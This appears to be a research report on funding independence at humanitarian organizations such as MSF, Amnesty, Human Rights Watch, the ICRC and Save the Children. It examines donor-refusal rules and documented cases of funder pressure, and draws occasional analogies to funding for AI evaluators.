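MSF does not accept money from governments or other parties directly involved in a conflict it is responding to. Oxfam has applied a similar rule to particular wars, refusing money from governments fighting in them while still taking government grants elsewhere. This keeps a warring party from funding a clinic or food convoy that needs its enemies' permission to operate. An organization that depends on public grants also loses less income this way than it would by refusing all government money.

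The organization's leaders have to decide who is "directly involved", which can be difficult because a government may send weapons, intelligence or money without sending troops. A war can also start after an organization has signed contracts, so the organization may find that one side is already paying its staff.

Since 2016, MSF has also refused money from the European Union, its member states and Norway in protest at EU decisions on migration. The refusal covers MSF's projects worldwide, including those that don't involve migrants. An evaluator could similarly refuse a company's money because of what the company had done, without treating all AI companies alike.

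The ban does not cover every public body in Europe. MSF's *2025 in figures* lists among its funders regional councils and municipalities in France and Luxembourg, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the health agency Unitaid. European governments help finance both the Global Fund and Unitaid, so MSF evidently does not try to trace all its funding back to national governments.

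### Refusing a donor's conditions

An organization can accept a donor but refuse the donor's terms. Amnesty takes restricted money only for work already in its plans or approved by a senior manager. Its offices must refuse a gift that would damage Amnesty's purposes, for example by diverting its programme or by being too large to absorb. Longer-term funding agreements with companies or governments must also let Amnesty end the relationship if the funder violates its human rights principles.

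These rules address the drift that earmarking causes. About 91 percent of Amnesty's income is unrestricted, as was 88 percent of MSF's in 2025. MSF is also trying a compromise between earmarked and unrestricted funding with its International Emergency Fund, which raised €9.3 million in 2025. MSF spent more than half of it in Palestine and the rest in Sudan, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Afghanistan.

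Checking a grant's written conditions cannot show whether the recipient censors itself because it worries about its next grant. Managers can also write the strategic plan with a donor's interests in mind, so that the donor's earmarked grants fit the plan.

### Case-by-case review

No list can anticipate every donor, so many organizations review some gifts individually. MSF's Eastern Africa office has a "grey zone" that includes gambling, fast fashion, medical publishing and large technology companies. It is cautious about technology companies because of their "extraordinary power". MSIAP's *Donation Acceptance Policy* (2026), from the Asia Pacific arm of a reproductive health charity, calls for due diligence on data, technology and pharmaceutical companies. MSF refuses money from pharmaceutical companies outright.

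In the Eastern Africa office, the director of communications and fundraising can decide on corporate gifts below about €10,000. Larger gifts go to a committee made up of that director, the general director, the finance director and the treasurer. The committee has three business days to accept, restructure or reject the gift.

This arrangement is quick, but it gives the fundraisers a lot of influence. Their team does the research, their director or a delegate writes the summary, and the director then helps decide. The committee can also amend the policy. Outsiders cannot check whether the office treats similar donors alike, because it keeps its dealings with companies confidential unless the company agrees to disclosure.

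Amnesty has a more elaborate procedure. It screens every gift from a company or government, and gifts from individuals and foundations above €10,000 a year. Staff first search the web for the donor's name alongside words such as "human rights" and "criticism". If they need to go further, they look for links to abuses such as torture or forced labour, and then for risks to Amnesty's reputation, including whether Amnesty has criticized the donor in its own reports. Colleagues review the result. An office's director can approve institutional gifts of up to €400,000, and Amnesty's secretary general decides on larger ones.

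Reviewers can catch a donor like BlackRock, which a list of banned industries would miss. But the size of the gift affects their judgement. Amnesty's guidelines base the decision on whether a donation would do the organization more harm than good, and a bigger donation can do more good. An organization that bans tobacco money refuses a tobacco company whether it offers €10,000 or €10 million. Amnesty does have a firm rule for the most direct conflicts, which is to refuse contributions from companies that its campaigns target.

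### How the ICRC takes government money

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war, helps families find missing relatives and reminds armies of their duties under the law of war. Governments provide most of its money, and some of them fight in the wars where it works or arm the warring parties. Under MSF's rule, the ICRC would have to refuse a large part of its funding.

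The ICRC relies on its legal position for access to prisoners of war. It is a private Swiss association, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949 name it and give its delegates the right to visit these prisoners. A government that stops paying the ICRC still has to allow the visits. Warring parties sometimes refuse, in breach of the conventions. The ICRC also keeps most of what it learns on the visits confidential, which gives governments another reason to let it in. AI evaluators are in a much weaker position because outside testing of frontier models still depends largely on the consent of the companies that develop them.

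The ICRC also spreads its funding over many governments and asks them to earmark it loosely. A government might name a region or a country and leave the ICRC to choose the projects. This protects the ICRC's decisions from any one donor's preferences but does less to protect its budget, because a few wealthy governments give much of the money and may all cut aid in the same year. The Geneva Conventions, which require governments to admit the ICRC's delegates, do not require them to fund the visits.

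The table compares these rules. Accounts do not record money that an organization refuses, so the last column shows, where possible, how much each organization still receives from the kind of donor its rule covers.

| Organization | Rule | Exceptions | Share of income affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSF, governments | Refuses parties to a conflict it is responding to, and the EU, its member states and Norway | Other governments, European local authorities, some international funds | Public institutions gave 0.96 percent in 2025 |
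| MSF-USA and other MSF offices, companies | Refuse arms, tobacco, extraction and pharmaceuticals, and usually alcohol | Vary by office | Companies of all kinds gave 3 percent of MSF's income in 2025 |
| Amnesty International, governments | Refuses government money | Human rights education | Part of the 9 percent of income that is restricted |
| Amnesty International, ceiling | Companies, foundations and governments may not supply most of an office's income | Regional director's permission | Up to half of an office's income |
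| Human Rights Watch | Refuses direct and indirect government money | None stated | No income from governments allowed |
| Oxfam | Has refused governments fighting in a particular war | Other government grants | Depends on the war |
| ICRC | Accepts government money but seeks loose earmarking | Some tighter earmarks | Governments provide most of its income |

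## When have funders changed what humanitarian organizations said or did?

Showing that a funder changed an organization's behaviour requires evidence that the funder applied pressure or set a condition, and that the organization would otherwise have acted differently. A written condition is strong evidence of pressure, a reported instruction is weaker, and a decision whose timing suited the funder is the weakest. A change in behaviour is harder to prove because nobody can observe what the organization would have done without the money.

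### Human Rights Watch and a Saudi businessman

Human Rights Watch takes no government money, but in 2012 it accepted a gift from the Saudi property billionaire Mohamed Bin Issa Al Jaber. Its executive director, Kenneth Roth, signed a memorandum that barred the organization from spending the money on LGBT rights in the Middle East and North Africa. The gift was $470,000, according to The Intercept's *Human Rights Watch Took Money From Saudi Businessman* (2020), and a final instalment never arrived.

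In 2010 the organization had reported that managers at Al Jaber's construction company, Jadawel International, took migrant workers' passports and let their residency permits lapse, so workers who complained about unpaid wages risked arrest. Roth told The Intercept that Al Jaber promised to fix these abuses and sent documents to show that he had. The two sides then discussed a gift, pending confirmation that the abuses had stopped.

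Al Jaber's foundation announced the grant on its website in 2013, but the board of Human Rights Watch learned of it only shortly before the scandal became public. In February 2020, after The Intercept began asking questions, Human Rights Watch (2020) announced that it had returned the money and called the original decision "deeply regrettable". The board's email to staff described a pledge that excluded work on a group whose rights the organization defends. Al Jaber said that, in his view, the gift had carried no such condition, which is hard to reconcile with the email.

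The condition seems to have had little effect on the work it covered. In 2013 Human Rights Watch joined a letter to Iran's president about LGBT rights and documented abuses against transgender people in Kuwait, and in 2014 it published reports on LGBT rights in Morocco, Egypt and Syria. It could pay for this work from other income. The gift may have softened Human Rights Watch's scrutiny of Jadawel, which would be more worrying, but neither the organization's statement nor The Intercept's article covers what it did about the company after 2012. An AI evaluator would invite the same suspicion if it accepted a company's assurances about a fault and then accepted the company's money.

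Human Rights Watch already had a rule that might have stopped the gift. Its *Policies and Guidelines on Donations* (2012), which its board approved that October, let it refuse money that might undermine its "credibility, independence, or reputation". After the scandal, it added a specific ban on conditions that exclude particular social groups or fundamental rights.

### Pressure on American aid agencies after September 11

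A government can put pressure on many organizations at once. On October 26, 2001, less than three weeks after the United States began bombing Afghanistan, Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to NGO leaders in Washington. He called NGOs "an important part of our combat team" and a "force multiplier", a military term for something that makes an army more effective than its size alone would. He also promised to respect their independence and said they were valuable because they were "not an arm of government" (full text in Washington File, *Powell Attacks Terrorists as Threat to Civilization*, 2001).

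There is no sign that the speech changed what any NGO did, but it could still have hurt them. A Taliban commander who heard aid workers described as part of the American combat team had a reason to treat them as enemies, even those who had never taken American money, so funding independence does not protect against this.

In May 2003 Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), addressed the annual forum of InterAction, an alliance of about 160 American relief and development organizations. According to InterAction's account, *USAID Administrator* in Monday Developments, he said that NGOs and contractors "are an arm of the U.S. government" and threatened to tear up their contracts if they did not advertise their American funding.

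However, in USAID's transcript, *Remarks by Andrew S. Natsios, Administrator, USAID* (Natsios, 2003), Natsios recalls saying these things to commercial contractors in Iraq, and he tells the NGOs that "your grants allow you some independence". The transcript ends before the questions, so he may have said something closer to InterAction's version while answering them. USAID did not dispute that version when Reuters reported it.

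Even the milder version contains a threat. Natsios complained that Afghan villagers did not connect NGO projects with the United States, and gave this as his reason for choosing contractors. He also warned that NGOs unable to measure their results would lose their funding to "other partners". He had a chart handed out to show that NGOs still received 60 percent of USAID's procurement, against 23 percent for private firms. In Iraq the balance was very different. By October 2003 American companies held more than $1 billion in civilian reconstruction contracts, far more than NGOs received, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *With us or against us?*

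Within a week of the speech, USAID selected five NGOs for a community programme in Iraq. The Center for Effective Government's *NGO's Stretched on Iraq, Flogged Over International Advocacy Role* (2003) reported that the grant terms required the NGOs to clear any publicity about the work with USAID and to keep mentioning who had paid for it. NGO officials told Reuters, whose story ran in Dawn, that USAID had never before put such a restriction in its agreements. Reuters valued the programme at $70 million and the Center at $7 million, so one figure is probably off by a factor of ten.

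By late June, three of the five had accepted the clause. Two of them, ACDI/VOCA and International Relief and Development, said they could live with it. Mercy Corps and Save the Children US had negotiated different wording but were still deciding whether to sign. Mercy Corps also reserved the right to suspend its project if USAID violated its guidelines.

The Humanitarian Practice Network's article reports that when InterAction polled its members at the start of the Iraq crisis, nearly all the American NGOs said they would refuse money from the military-controlled authority there. Within months, nearly all had taken some. Most already got over half their funding from governments, which may have influenced them, but they may also have changed their minds about what Iraqis needed. The article also describes attempts by the US government to muzzle NGOs' press statements, which the NGOs resisted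 with mixed success. People inside USAID dismissed talk of a campaign against NGOs as a conspiracy theory.

### Save the Children and the invasion of Iraq

Save the Children is an alliance of national charities that share a name but have separate budgets. In April 2003 its British member accused coalition forces of breaching the Geneva Conventions. It said they had broken an agreement to let a plane land in northern Iraq with food and medical supplies for 40,000 people, and that children were dying because of the delay.

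Within hours the American charity demanded that the British one withdraw the statement. *How British Charity Was Silenced on Iraq* (Maguire, 2003) quotes emails from Dianne Sherman, who ran the American charity's public affairs. She wrote that the statement "attacks the US military" and worried about the consequences, including "affecting our future funding from the government". The American charity got about 60 percent of its income, nearly £71 million a year, from government grants and contracts. Sherman proposed joint messages that left out any criticism of the invasion.

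The British charity removed an American press officer's name from the release and said that it should have consulted her before using it, but it did not retract the statement, so Maguire's headline goes too far. A source inside the charity told Maguire that the charity also promised to show the Americans all future statements on Iraq before publication, and that it then toned some of them down. Its April 25 statement, which the source said the Americans had cleared, mentioned looted hospitals but not the coalition troops who had stood by. The charity replied that it decided for itself whether to make changes its partners suggested, and that its later statements differed because the situation "had moved on".

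The emails are strong evidence of pressure from the American charity, and they mention money explicitly. They don't show that anyone in the US government had complained. The claim that later statements were softer rests on one anonymous source and a reading of the April 25 text. Ken Caldwell, the British charity's director of international operations, publicly confirmed the disagreement but attributed it to different views about tactics, according to Dawn's *Charity faces American pressure on Gaza* (2003).

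The same article describes another quarrel a month later. Sherman complained that the British charity had published a statement against Israel's blockade of Gaza without her approval. She may have objected to the criticism itself or only to not being consulted. Save the Children UK first said it had no record of any such email, then stopped answering questions on the story after the Guardian said it had one.

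An analysis of the British charity's funders would not have revealed this risk, because the American government grants went to a different organization. The two charities shared a name, and that was enough for one's funding to constrain what the other said.

### Serco, British Gas and EDF

The British charity was also nervous about its corporate donors. In 2002 its staff wrote a report for a UN summit on sustainable development, with a chapter that criticized private finance initiatives, in which companies build and run public services such as hospitals. Senior managers deleted the chapter just before printing. Serco, a company that ran hospitals, prisons and schools for the government, had raised £626,500 for the charity.

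Maguire found no sign that Serco had asked for anything, but he found emails in which one employee warned that such criticism was making corporate sponsors "edgy" and a fundraiser described her "tricky position" with Serco. The charity said the chapter needed more work and there was no time to finish it before the summit. Both explanations could be true. If managers have several reasons to be unhappy with a chapter, a donor's likely reaction can determine what they decide, even if nobody mentions it in the final decision.

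Similar allegations came up in December 2013, when the BBC programme Panorama investigated several large charities. Dominic Nutt, who ran Save the Children's press team until 2009, said he prepared criticism of British Gas's price rises every year, and his superiors always stopped it. He remembered the reason as "We can't do that, because we take money from British Gas", according to the BBC's *Comic Relief money invested in arms and tobacco shares*. The company's partnership with the charity brought in £1.5 million over ten years.

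Save the Children "totally refuted" this and pointed to its January 2012 campaign on fuel poverty, which criticized all six big energy suppliers. But the campaign also praised British Gas for doing the most for poorer families, and the charity did not disclose that the company was a partner. Nutt had left by then, so the campaign does not contradict his account of earlier years.

The case of EDF, another supplier, is better documented. In November 2012 Save the Children was one of three finalists for a partnership with EDF worth £600,000 over three years. *The price of charity* (Milmo, 2013) published emails from the charity's corporate partnerships team about planned media coverage of energy prices. An employee had discussed the coverage with EDF, whose staff feared that a single story would "provoke a huge attack on them" and wanted to work with "a positive organisation". Four days later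 a colleague wrote that someone senior felt "we should not risk the EDF partnership".

EDF was still choosing between three charities, so it did not have to make a threat. Save the Children said the idea for a campaign "didn't get to first base" because of separate work on child poverty. EDF gave the partnership to another charity anyway.

EDF's money would have come to £200,000 a year at a charity that raised almost £300 million, or less than 0.1 percent of its income. That would barely affect a Herfindahl index of the charity's funding. But the partnerships team had a large stake in the deal. Its job was to win deals like this one, and corporate income had grown from £3.9 million in 2009 to £22.5 million in 2013. Even when an organization is financially independent of a donor, some of its employees may not be, and if those employees can delay a press release, the donor has some influence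 over what the organization says.

### The soda tax campaigns

In late 2009 Save the Children's American charity received $3.5 million from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to fight childhood obesity. Local groups in Mississippi, New Mexico and Washington State used some of the money to push for taxes on sugary drinks. In 2010 the charity itself paid for lobbyists and polling in Philadelphia and Washington, DC. Then in October it told activists that it would no longer support soda taxes. Neuman (2010) reported in *Save the Children Breaks with Soda Tax Effort* that the charity's executives were seeking a major grant from Coca-Cola at the time.

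The withdrawal came a month before voters in Washington State repealed a small tax on soft drinks. The industry's trade association had spent $16.5 million on the repeal campaign, more than forty times as much as the tax's supporters. A Seattle advocacy group that had received $25,000 from Save the Children for its soda tax work called the decision "a significant loss".

*Probing Soda Company Sponsorship of Health Groups* (Boston University School of Public Health, 2016) describes a study that uses Save the Children as an example of how sponsorship can silence health organizations. According to the study, the charity dropped its campaign for soda taxes after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. (The school disclosed that it had just accepted a small PepsiCo donation for its anniversary gala.) But PepsiCo's foundation made its $5 million grant early in 2009, before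 the campaign began, so the grant did not keep the charity from starting one.

The Coca-Cola talks are more suspicious because the grant under discussion was much larger than the roughly $400,000 the company had given since 1991. Carolyn Miles, the charity's chief operating officer, denied any connection. She said the issue was controversial among the charity's "constituents" and not central to its American work. She acknowledged that these constituents included corporate donors but said fundraising had played no part. Both drinks companies denied asking for a change.

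Six years later, the charity told BeverageDaily (*Big soda sponsoring US health organizations is a conflict of interest*, 2016) that it had been part of a coalition whose issues included the soda tax, and that it had left to concentrate on early childhood education. But in 2010 the director of its own obesity campaign had told Neuman that "we really took the lead" in Philadelphia and Washington. The later account understates the reversal, although wanting to concentrate on education is consistent with Miles's explanation.

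In a case like this, timing alone can't show whether the company influenced the charity. Suppose that 20 out of 100 charities in this position let a drinks company influence their policy, and 80 percent of those drop the campaign, while 20 percent of the other 80 drop it for reasons of their own. Sixteen charities then withdraw under influence and sixteen without it, so when an outsider sees a charity withdraw, the odds that it was influenced are even. The outsider would need something like the EDF emails to judge the cause with more confidence.

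The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation also had a position on soda taxes. Its officials had encouraged Save the Children to advocate for them, and the charity took up the issue only after receiving the foundation's grant. Supporters of the tax will notice this grant less than the money that may have ended the campaign.

### Comic Relief's investments

Comic Relief, a British charity that raises money for other charities through television appeals, invested money before spending it. Panorama found that in 2009 its investment funds held £630,000 of shares in the arms company BAE Systems, more than £300,000 in alcohol companies and nearly £3 million in tobacco companies. Its stated aims included helping people affected by conflict and reducing the harm from alcohol. It had also given over £300,000 to a tuberculosis charity that blamed smoking for perhaps a fifth of cases worldwide.

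Comic Relief argued that its duty was to seek the best return on its investments. The writer Paul Vallely defended it on the same grounds, claiming that ethical investment since 2003 would have left it with £20 million less for its projects. The head of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, agreed that a charity may aim for the maximum return, but said it was wrong to conclude that it cannot have an ethical policy.

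Nobody showed that Comic Relief's shares had influenced any grant, so the case is evidence of a conflict of interest but not of capture. A foundation that holds shares in AI companies while funding research on their risks has a similar conflict. The case was also hard for outsiders to check, because by the time of the broadcast Comic Relief had changed its accounts in a way that hid which funds it used.

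Publicity quickly led Comic Relief to change its investment policy. In May 2014, when its portfolio was worth £138 million, the charity promised to stop investing in arms, alcohol and tobacco, according to Civil Society's *Comic Relief plans new investment policy 'in line with ethos'* (2014). The policy set out in Comic Relief (2017) excludes drinks companies only if alcohol is their primary business. It also commits the charity to publishing a list of its funds and any single investment above £5 million.

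### Grading the evidence

| Case | Money at stake | Evidence of pressure | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | $470,000 | Written condition, which the donor disputes | None on LGBT rights, where work continued |
| USAID's media clause, 2003 | $7 million or $70 million for five NGOs | Written condition | Three NGOs accepted it |
| Save the Children UK on Iraq, 2003 | The American charity's government funding, about £71 million a year | Emailed demands from the American charity | One anonymous source, and a milder later statement |
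| Save the Children UK and Serco, 2002 | £626,500 raised in total | Worried emails among staff, nothing from Serco | Deleted chapter |
| Save the Children UK and British Gas, to 2009 | £1.5 million over ten years | Instructions that a former manager reported | The same manager's account |
| Save the Children UK and EDF, 2012 | £600,000 over three years, never received | Emails that record EDF's concerns | No campaign ran, but the charity says it had not planned one |
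| Save the Children US and soda taxes, 2010 | $5 million from PepsiCo and a possible larger gift from Coca-Cola | Timing alone | Announced withdrawal |
| Comic Relief, 2009 | About £3.9 million in shares | None | None |

The written condition on the Human Rights Watch gift had no visible effect on the work it named. No document explains the soda tax reversal, although it was public and complete. USAID's clause is the strongest case because it was in writing and three organizations agreed to it, but nobody has identified a particular statement that USAID blocked.

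None of the published documents contains a funder's order to drop a specific criticism. In the Save the Children emails, employees and a sister organization, not funders, brought up the risk to funding. Six of the eight cases involve Save the Children's British or American charity, but that may be due more to who leaked emails than to any difference between Save the Children and other organizations.

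### Short contracts and the Goma refugee camps

An organization may also keep quiet about its own failures. In *The NGO Scramble* (2002), the political scientist Alexander Cooley and the sociologist James Ron argued that donors who make NGOs compete for short, renewable contracts give them a reason to hide bad news. The donor relies on the NGO to report how a project is going, and the NGO knows the report will affect its next contract.

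Admitting failure is much riskier for an agency on a short contract. Suppose an agency has a one-year contract worth $1 million, and admitting a failure would cut its chance of renewal from 90 percent to 50 percent. The admission would cost it an expected $400,000 the following year. If it had four years left on a secure five-year contract, it would lose nothing the following year and would have time to fix the problem before the donor decided on renewal.

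Competition among NGOs makes this worse. In resource dependence terms, every new NGO gives the donor another alternative and so weakens the position of the existing ones. Cooley and Ron saw "organizational insecurity, competitive pressures, and fiscal uncertainty" in the growing number of NGOs, rather than a healthy global civil society with more independent voices.

Their account of Goma, a town in what was then Zaire, applies the argument to an extreme case. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, hundreds of thousands of Rwandans, including members of the Hutu militias that had carried out the killing, fled to camps around the town. According to openDemocracy, almost 150 humanitarian organizations arrived within two months, the militias used aid for military purposes, and local elites manipulated it for their own benefit.

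An agency that saw supplies going to militias could protest, leave or carry on. It might lose its contract if it protested too loudly. If it left, one of the many other agencies could take over its work, so the militias would still get their supplies and the agency would have given up its income for nothing. Each agency could reason this way even if all of them would have preferred to confront the militias together. A joint threat to withdraw would have been far more powerful, but any agency that stayed could have taken over the others' contracts.

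Agencies had humanitarian as well as financial reasons to stay. The camps held children and other people who had killed nobody and needed food and clean water. An agency with guaranteed funding might have stayed to help them and kept quiet to protect its access. Some agencies did leave, so the financial incentive could be resisted. The contracts mattered because they favored staying, as the humanitarian reasons did, and this made it hard for anyone, including the agencies' own managers, to tell which had decided the matter.

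## What have refusals cost humanitarian organizations, and what did they gain?

An organization that refuses money rarely bears the whole loss. Its patients may go without treatment, another agency may take over the work, or private donors may replace the money. The gains are harder to establish, because a government or company that changes its behavior after a refusal usually had other reasons to do so.

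### MSF and European governments

In March 2016 Turkey agreed to stop migrants from crossing to Europe in return for money and political concessions from the European Union. Three months later, MSF announced that it would take no more money from the EU or its member states. It particularly objected to the deal's €1 billion in humanitarian aid, which it said rewarded border control when aid should go where people need it most. MSF was also treating the people affected, and its medics had seen an estimated 200,000 patients in Europe and on the Mediterranean in the previous 18 months.

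MSF received €19 million from EU institutions and €37 million from member states in 2015, according to its *EU States' Dangerous Approach to Migration puts Asylum in Jeopardy Worldwide* (2016). DW's *MSF rejects EU funds over 'shameful' migrant policy* (2016) put this at about 8 percent of MSF's funding, which is probably too high. Private sources supplied 92 percent, so the other 8 percent had to cover all public money, including €6.8 million from Norway, which is not in the EU.

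Because the refusal applied worldwide, patients with no connection to the Turkey deal could have lost services. The refusal does not seem to have done lasting damage to MSF's finances, but the accounts can't show whether a particular clinic closed or opened behind schedule in 2016.

There is no sign that the refusal changed European policy. Euronews (2016) reported that the European Commission said the deal was "delivering results" because fewer people were crossing the Aegean or drowning there. The EU was spending more than €1 billion a year on aid to refugees and could easily give MSF's €56 million to other agencies, so in resource dependence terms MSF had little power over European governments. MSF did gain the ability to attack their migration policy without taking their money.

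### Pfizer's free vaccine

In October 2016 MSF turned down a million free doses of Pfizer's pneumonia vaccine. Pneumonia had killed 920,000 children the year before, according to Business Insider's *Why Doctors Without Borders is turning down a million free pneumonia vaccines*. The offer would have covered about 333,000 children at three doses each, the usual course for infants.

In *There is no such thing as “free” vaccines*, Cone, the head of MSF's American office, explained the refusal. He repeated MSF's general objections that the supply of free medical products may stop and that donations help keep prices high. He added that companies often restrict where and for whom an organization may use donated vaccines, and that settling those terms can delay an emergency campaign. MSF had made an exception for two years and accepted donated doses from Pfizer and GSK, the other manufacturer, while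 urging both to lower their prices.

GSK lowered its price for humanitarian organizations in September 2016, as Sutton, the editor of The Medicine Maker, noted. Pfizer followed in November. GSK's cut came before the refusal became public, so the refusal is unlikely to explain it. Bad publicity from the refusal may have contributed to Pfizer's cut, but so may GSK's lower price and MSF's years of campaigning. The refusal may have hastened a cut that Pfizer would have made anyway.

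The value of the refusal depends heavily on how much it contributed to the price cut. Suppose MSF spends €3 million a year on the vaccine and the price falls from €10 to €3 a dose. MSF can then buy 1 million doses a year instead of 300,000. If the refusal caused the price cut, the extra 700,000 doses a year would make up for the million rejected doses in about 17 months. If the refusal only raised the chance of a cut by 10 percentage points, the expected gain would be 70,000 doses a year, and making up the loss would take more than 14 years. Savings for other humanitarian buyers would shorten both periods.

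### CARE and American food aid

CARE, one of the world's largest charities, gave up US government funding because it thought the funding itself did harm. Under a practice called monetization, the government bought crops from American agribusinesses, shipped them abroad, mostly on American vessels, and gave them to charities, which sold them in poor countries to pay for their programmes. Dugger (2007), in *CARE Turns Down Federal Funds for Food Aid*, reported that CARE was giving up about $45 million a year, about a quarter of the $180 million or so that all charities together received this way.

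Selling the food wasted money because CARE and Catholic Relief Services, the two largest sellers, recovered only 70 to 80 percent of what the government had paid for the food and shipping. If CARE's $45 million was its income from sales, the government had spent between $56 million and $64 million on the food and shipping behind those sales.

The sales could also hurt the farmers that CARE was trying to help. In Kenya, CARE used the proceeds to teach farmers such as Walter Otieno to grow sunflowers, which they sold to the cooking oil company Bidco. But Bidco had also bought almost 9,000 tonnes of American soybean oil from the food aid programme in 2003. Otieno's crop had lifted his family out of dire poverty, but CARE thought farmers like him would have done even better without the American oil.

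American law required charities to show that their sales would not discourage local farmers, but the charities picked the experts who judged this. One consultant concluded that they could safely sell up to 38,000 tonnes of vegetable oil in Kenya, about a tenth of what the country consumed. George Odo, a CARE official, disagreed in a memo.

Two food aid specialists, Daniel Maxwell and Christopher Barrett, made the case against monetization at CARE's headquarters in 2004. A senior vice president warned them that leaving the system would be like "an act of partial suicide". CARE decided in 2005 to leave anyway, by 2009. Meanwhile, it looked for other donors and tried to make some of its programmes profitable, for example by investing in a company that sold farmers' pineapples to Kenyan supermarkets.

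Other charities did not follow CARE. Save the Children and Catholic Relief Services agreed that monetization was inefficient but would not give it up unless Congress replaced the income with cash. World Vision and 14 other groups defended it, arguing that it could prevent spikes in food prices and did not hurt farmers. Former President Jimmy Carter told Dugger that the system had survived partly because charities that got money from it defended it. Refusing the money removed that incentive for CARE. Odo said that working as a government contractor had "compromised our ability to speak up when things went wrong".

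Kauck (2007), in *Examining the Performance of U.S. Trade and Food Aid Programs*, told a Senate committee about CARE's decision and asked Congress to provide more cash instead, at least 25 percent of the budget of Title II, the main food aid programme. The 2014 farm bill raised the maximum cash share from 13 to 20 percent. It also authorized $80 million a year for buying food closer to an emergency, according to CARE (2014). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Food Aid Programs* calls these changes modest, and monetization continued.

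CARE's refusal probably helped bring about the farm bill's changes to U.S. food aid, but it was not the main cause. Harrell's *CARE Turns Down U.S. Food Aid* quotes Barrett's view that the refusal removed a taboo on asking whether American grain could do harm. But the Bush administration had already proposed moving a quarter of the food aid budget into cash, and the farm bill came seven years after the refusal.

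### Tsunami donations that MSF did not need

MSF has also asked the public to stop giving. About a week after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004, it announced that it had enough money for its work there. By its first estimate, it had received about €41 million. Donations still reached €110 million, although MSF expected to need only €25 million for 2005, according to its *One year after the Indian Ocean tsunami disaster*.

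MSF then asked donors for permission to spend their money on other emergencies. Only 1 percent of those it reached requested a refund. By the end of 2005, MSF expected to have spent €24.7 million in the tsunami region and €65.4 million elsewhere, including on the malnutrition crisis in Niger, where its feeding centres admitted more than 60,000 severely malnourished children.

MSF's announcement annoyed or worried other charities. Some said they would cap their own appeals because they feared people would call them greedy. Others thought even mentioning a limit could frighten off donors at a critical time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough*. Some people may have given nothing to any charity because of the announcement, and no accounts would record those lost donations.

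MSF itself lost little by asking donors to release their earmarked money, and it gained a lot. It could then spend most of the money on neglected crises instead of inventing projects in Indonesia to use it up. This was possible because its donors were individuals who mostly trusted it to decide how to use their donations. A government ministry with a budget line for tsunami relief would have found it harder to agree.

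### The anti-prostitution pledge

From 2003, the United States required foreign groups that received its AIDS funding to oppose prostitution. Brazil refused in May 2005 and gave up the remaining $40 million of a five-year grant. It was the first country to take a public stand against the requirement, according to Salon's *Brazil won't be bullied* (2005).

Prostitution was legal in Brazil, and sex workers helped shape and carry out the country's AIDS policy. Pedro Chequer, who ran the AIDS programme, asked in The Nation's *Just Say Não*, "How could we ask prostitutes to take a position against themselves?" Groups that worked with prostitutes gave out as many as a million condoms a month, so a pledge that drove sex workers away could have caused more infections than the grant prevented. Chequer had already persuaded USAID to drop its emphasis on abstinence from the agreement, but the agency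 would not drop the pledge.

Brazil's refusal did not change American policy. In June 2005 USAID extended the anti-prostitution pledge to American organizations, although public pressure led it to exempt UN agencies and the Global Fund, as the Guttmacher Institute's *U.S. Government Denies HIV/AIDS Funds to Groups Lacking Anti-Prostitution Policy* describes. The next year USAID told Brazil it could not renew a $48 million grant, according to The Advocate's *Brazil refuses to bow to U.S. AIDS funding rule* (2006). Unlike a local charity, Brazil could look to its national budget to replace the money.

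American organizations went to court instead. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the pledge violated their right to free speech, because it required them to adopt the government's view. In 2020 it ruled that the Constitution did not give their foreign affiliates the same right, so the government could still demand the pledge from them. Unlike Brazil's refusal, the lawsuit got American organizations the money without the pledge, but it took years.

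### IPPF, MSI and the Mexico City Policy

The Mexico City Policy, which the Reagan administration announced in 1984, bars foreign NGOs that take certain US aid from providing or promoting abortion, even with other donors' money. Opponents call it the global gag rule. Republican presidents impose it and Democratic presidents lift it, so it had been in effect for 23 of the 42 years to 2026, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), a regularly updated guide from the American health policy organization KFF. In 2017 President Trump extended it from family planning aid to almost all US health aid.

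Very few organizations refused the 2017 terms. A US government review found that eight of 1,340 prime awardees (those funded directly) refused. *Global Health Assistance* (2020), by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, also counted organizations that received money through prime awardees. It found 54 refusals, worth $153 million, or 1.3 percent of about $12 billion in planned funding. Many of the organizations that accepted probably had no abortion work to give up, so these figures don't show that nearly everyone compromised.

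The International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF) and Marie Stopes International, now MSI Reproductive Choices, accounted for $79 million of the $153 million. MSI's *What is the US global gag rule and how has it expanded* (2026) puts the organization's loss at about $30 million a year. IPPF said at the time that it stood to lose $100 million. GAO counted only money left in existing awards, which may be why its figure is lower.

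In Madagascar, MSI cut its team of health workers from 539 to 139, and women lost access to contraception and cervical cancer care. Abortion was already almost entirely illegal there, so the cuts affected other services. Elsewhere, gaps in services were often temporary. GAO's *International Family Planning Assistance* (2022), which looked at Senegal, Uganda and a West African regional programme, found that new organizations filled most of them.

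Signing also left some patients with fewer services. According to GAO, some NGOs stopped offering services that the policy allowed because they were confused or afraid of breaking it. Some that had signed worked less with those that had refused, and they remained wary after President Biden lifted the policy in 2021, in case it came back.

The Mexico City Policy returned in January 2025. MSI refused again the next day and expected to lose $14 million, which it later raised to $15 million. It estimated that 2.6 million people would lose access to its services unless other donors stepped in (*MSI’s ‘unequivocal’ message to Donald Trump*, 2025). IPPF estimated its own loss from refusing at more than $60 million.

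A much broader version of the Mexico City Policy took effect on February 26, 2026. It covers most non-military aid and applies to American NGOs, international organizations and, at the State Department's discretion, foreign governments. It also bans promoting what the administration calls "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology". KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Latest Expansion of the Mexico City Policy* (2026) estimates, based on 2024 spending, that the rules could affect $39.8 billion a year and almost 2,600 direct recipients.

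The new rules can hurt an organization that refuses them even if it never wanted American money. A foreign NGO that accepts them may not give funds from any source to another foreign NGO that does the banned work. If a European foundation gives that NGO €1 million to share among local clinics, none of it can go to a clinic that provides abortions. But American NGOs may promote the banned activities with private money if they keep that work physically and financially separate.

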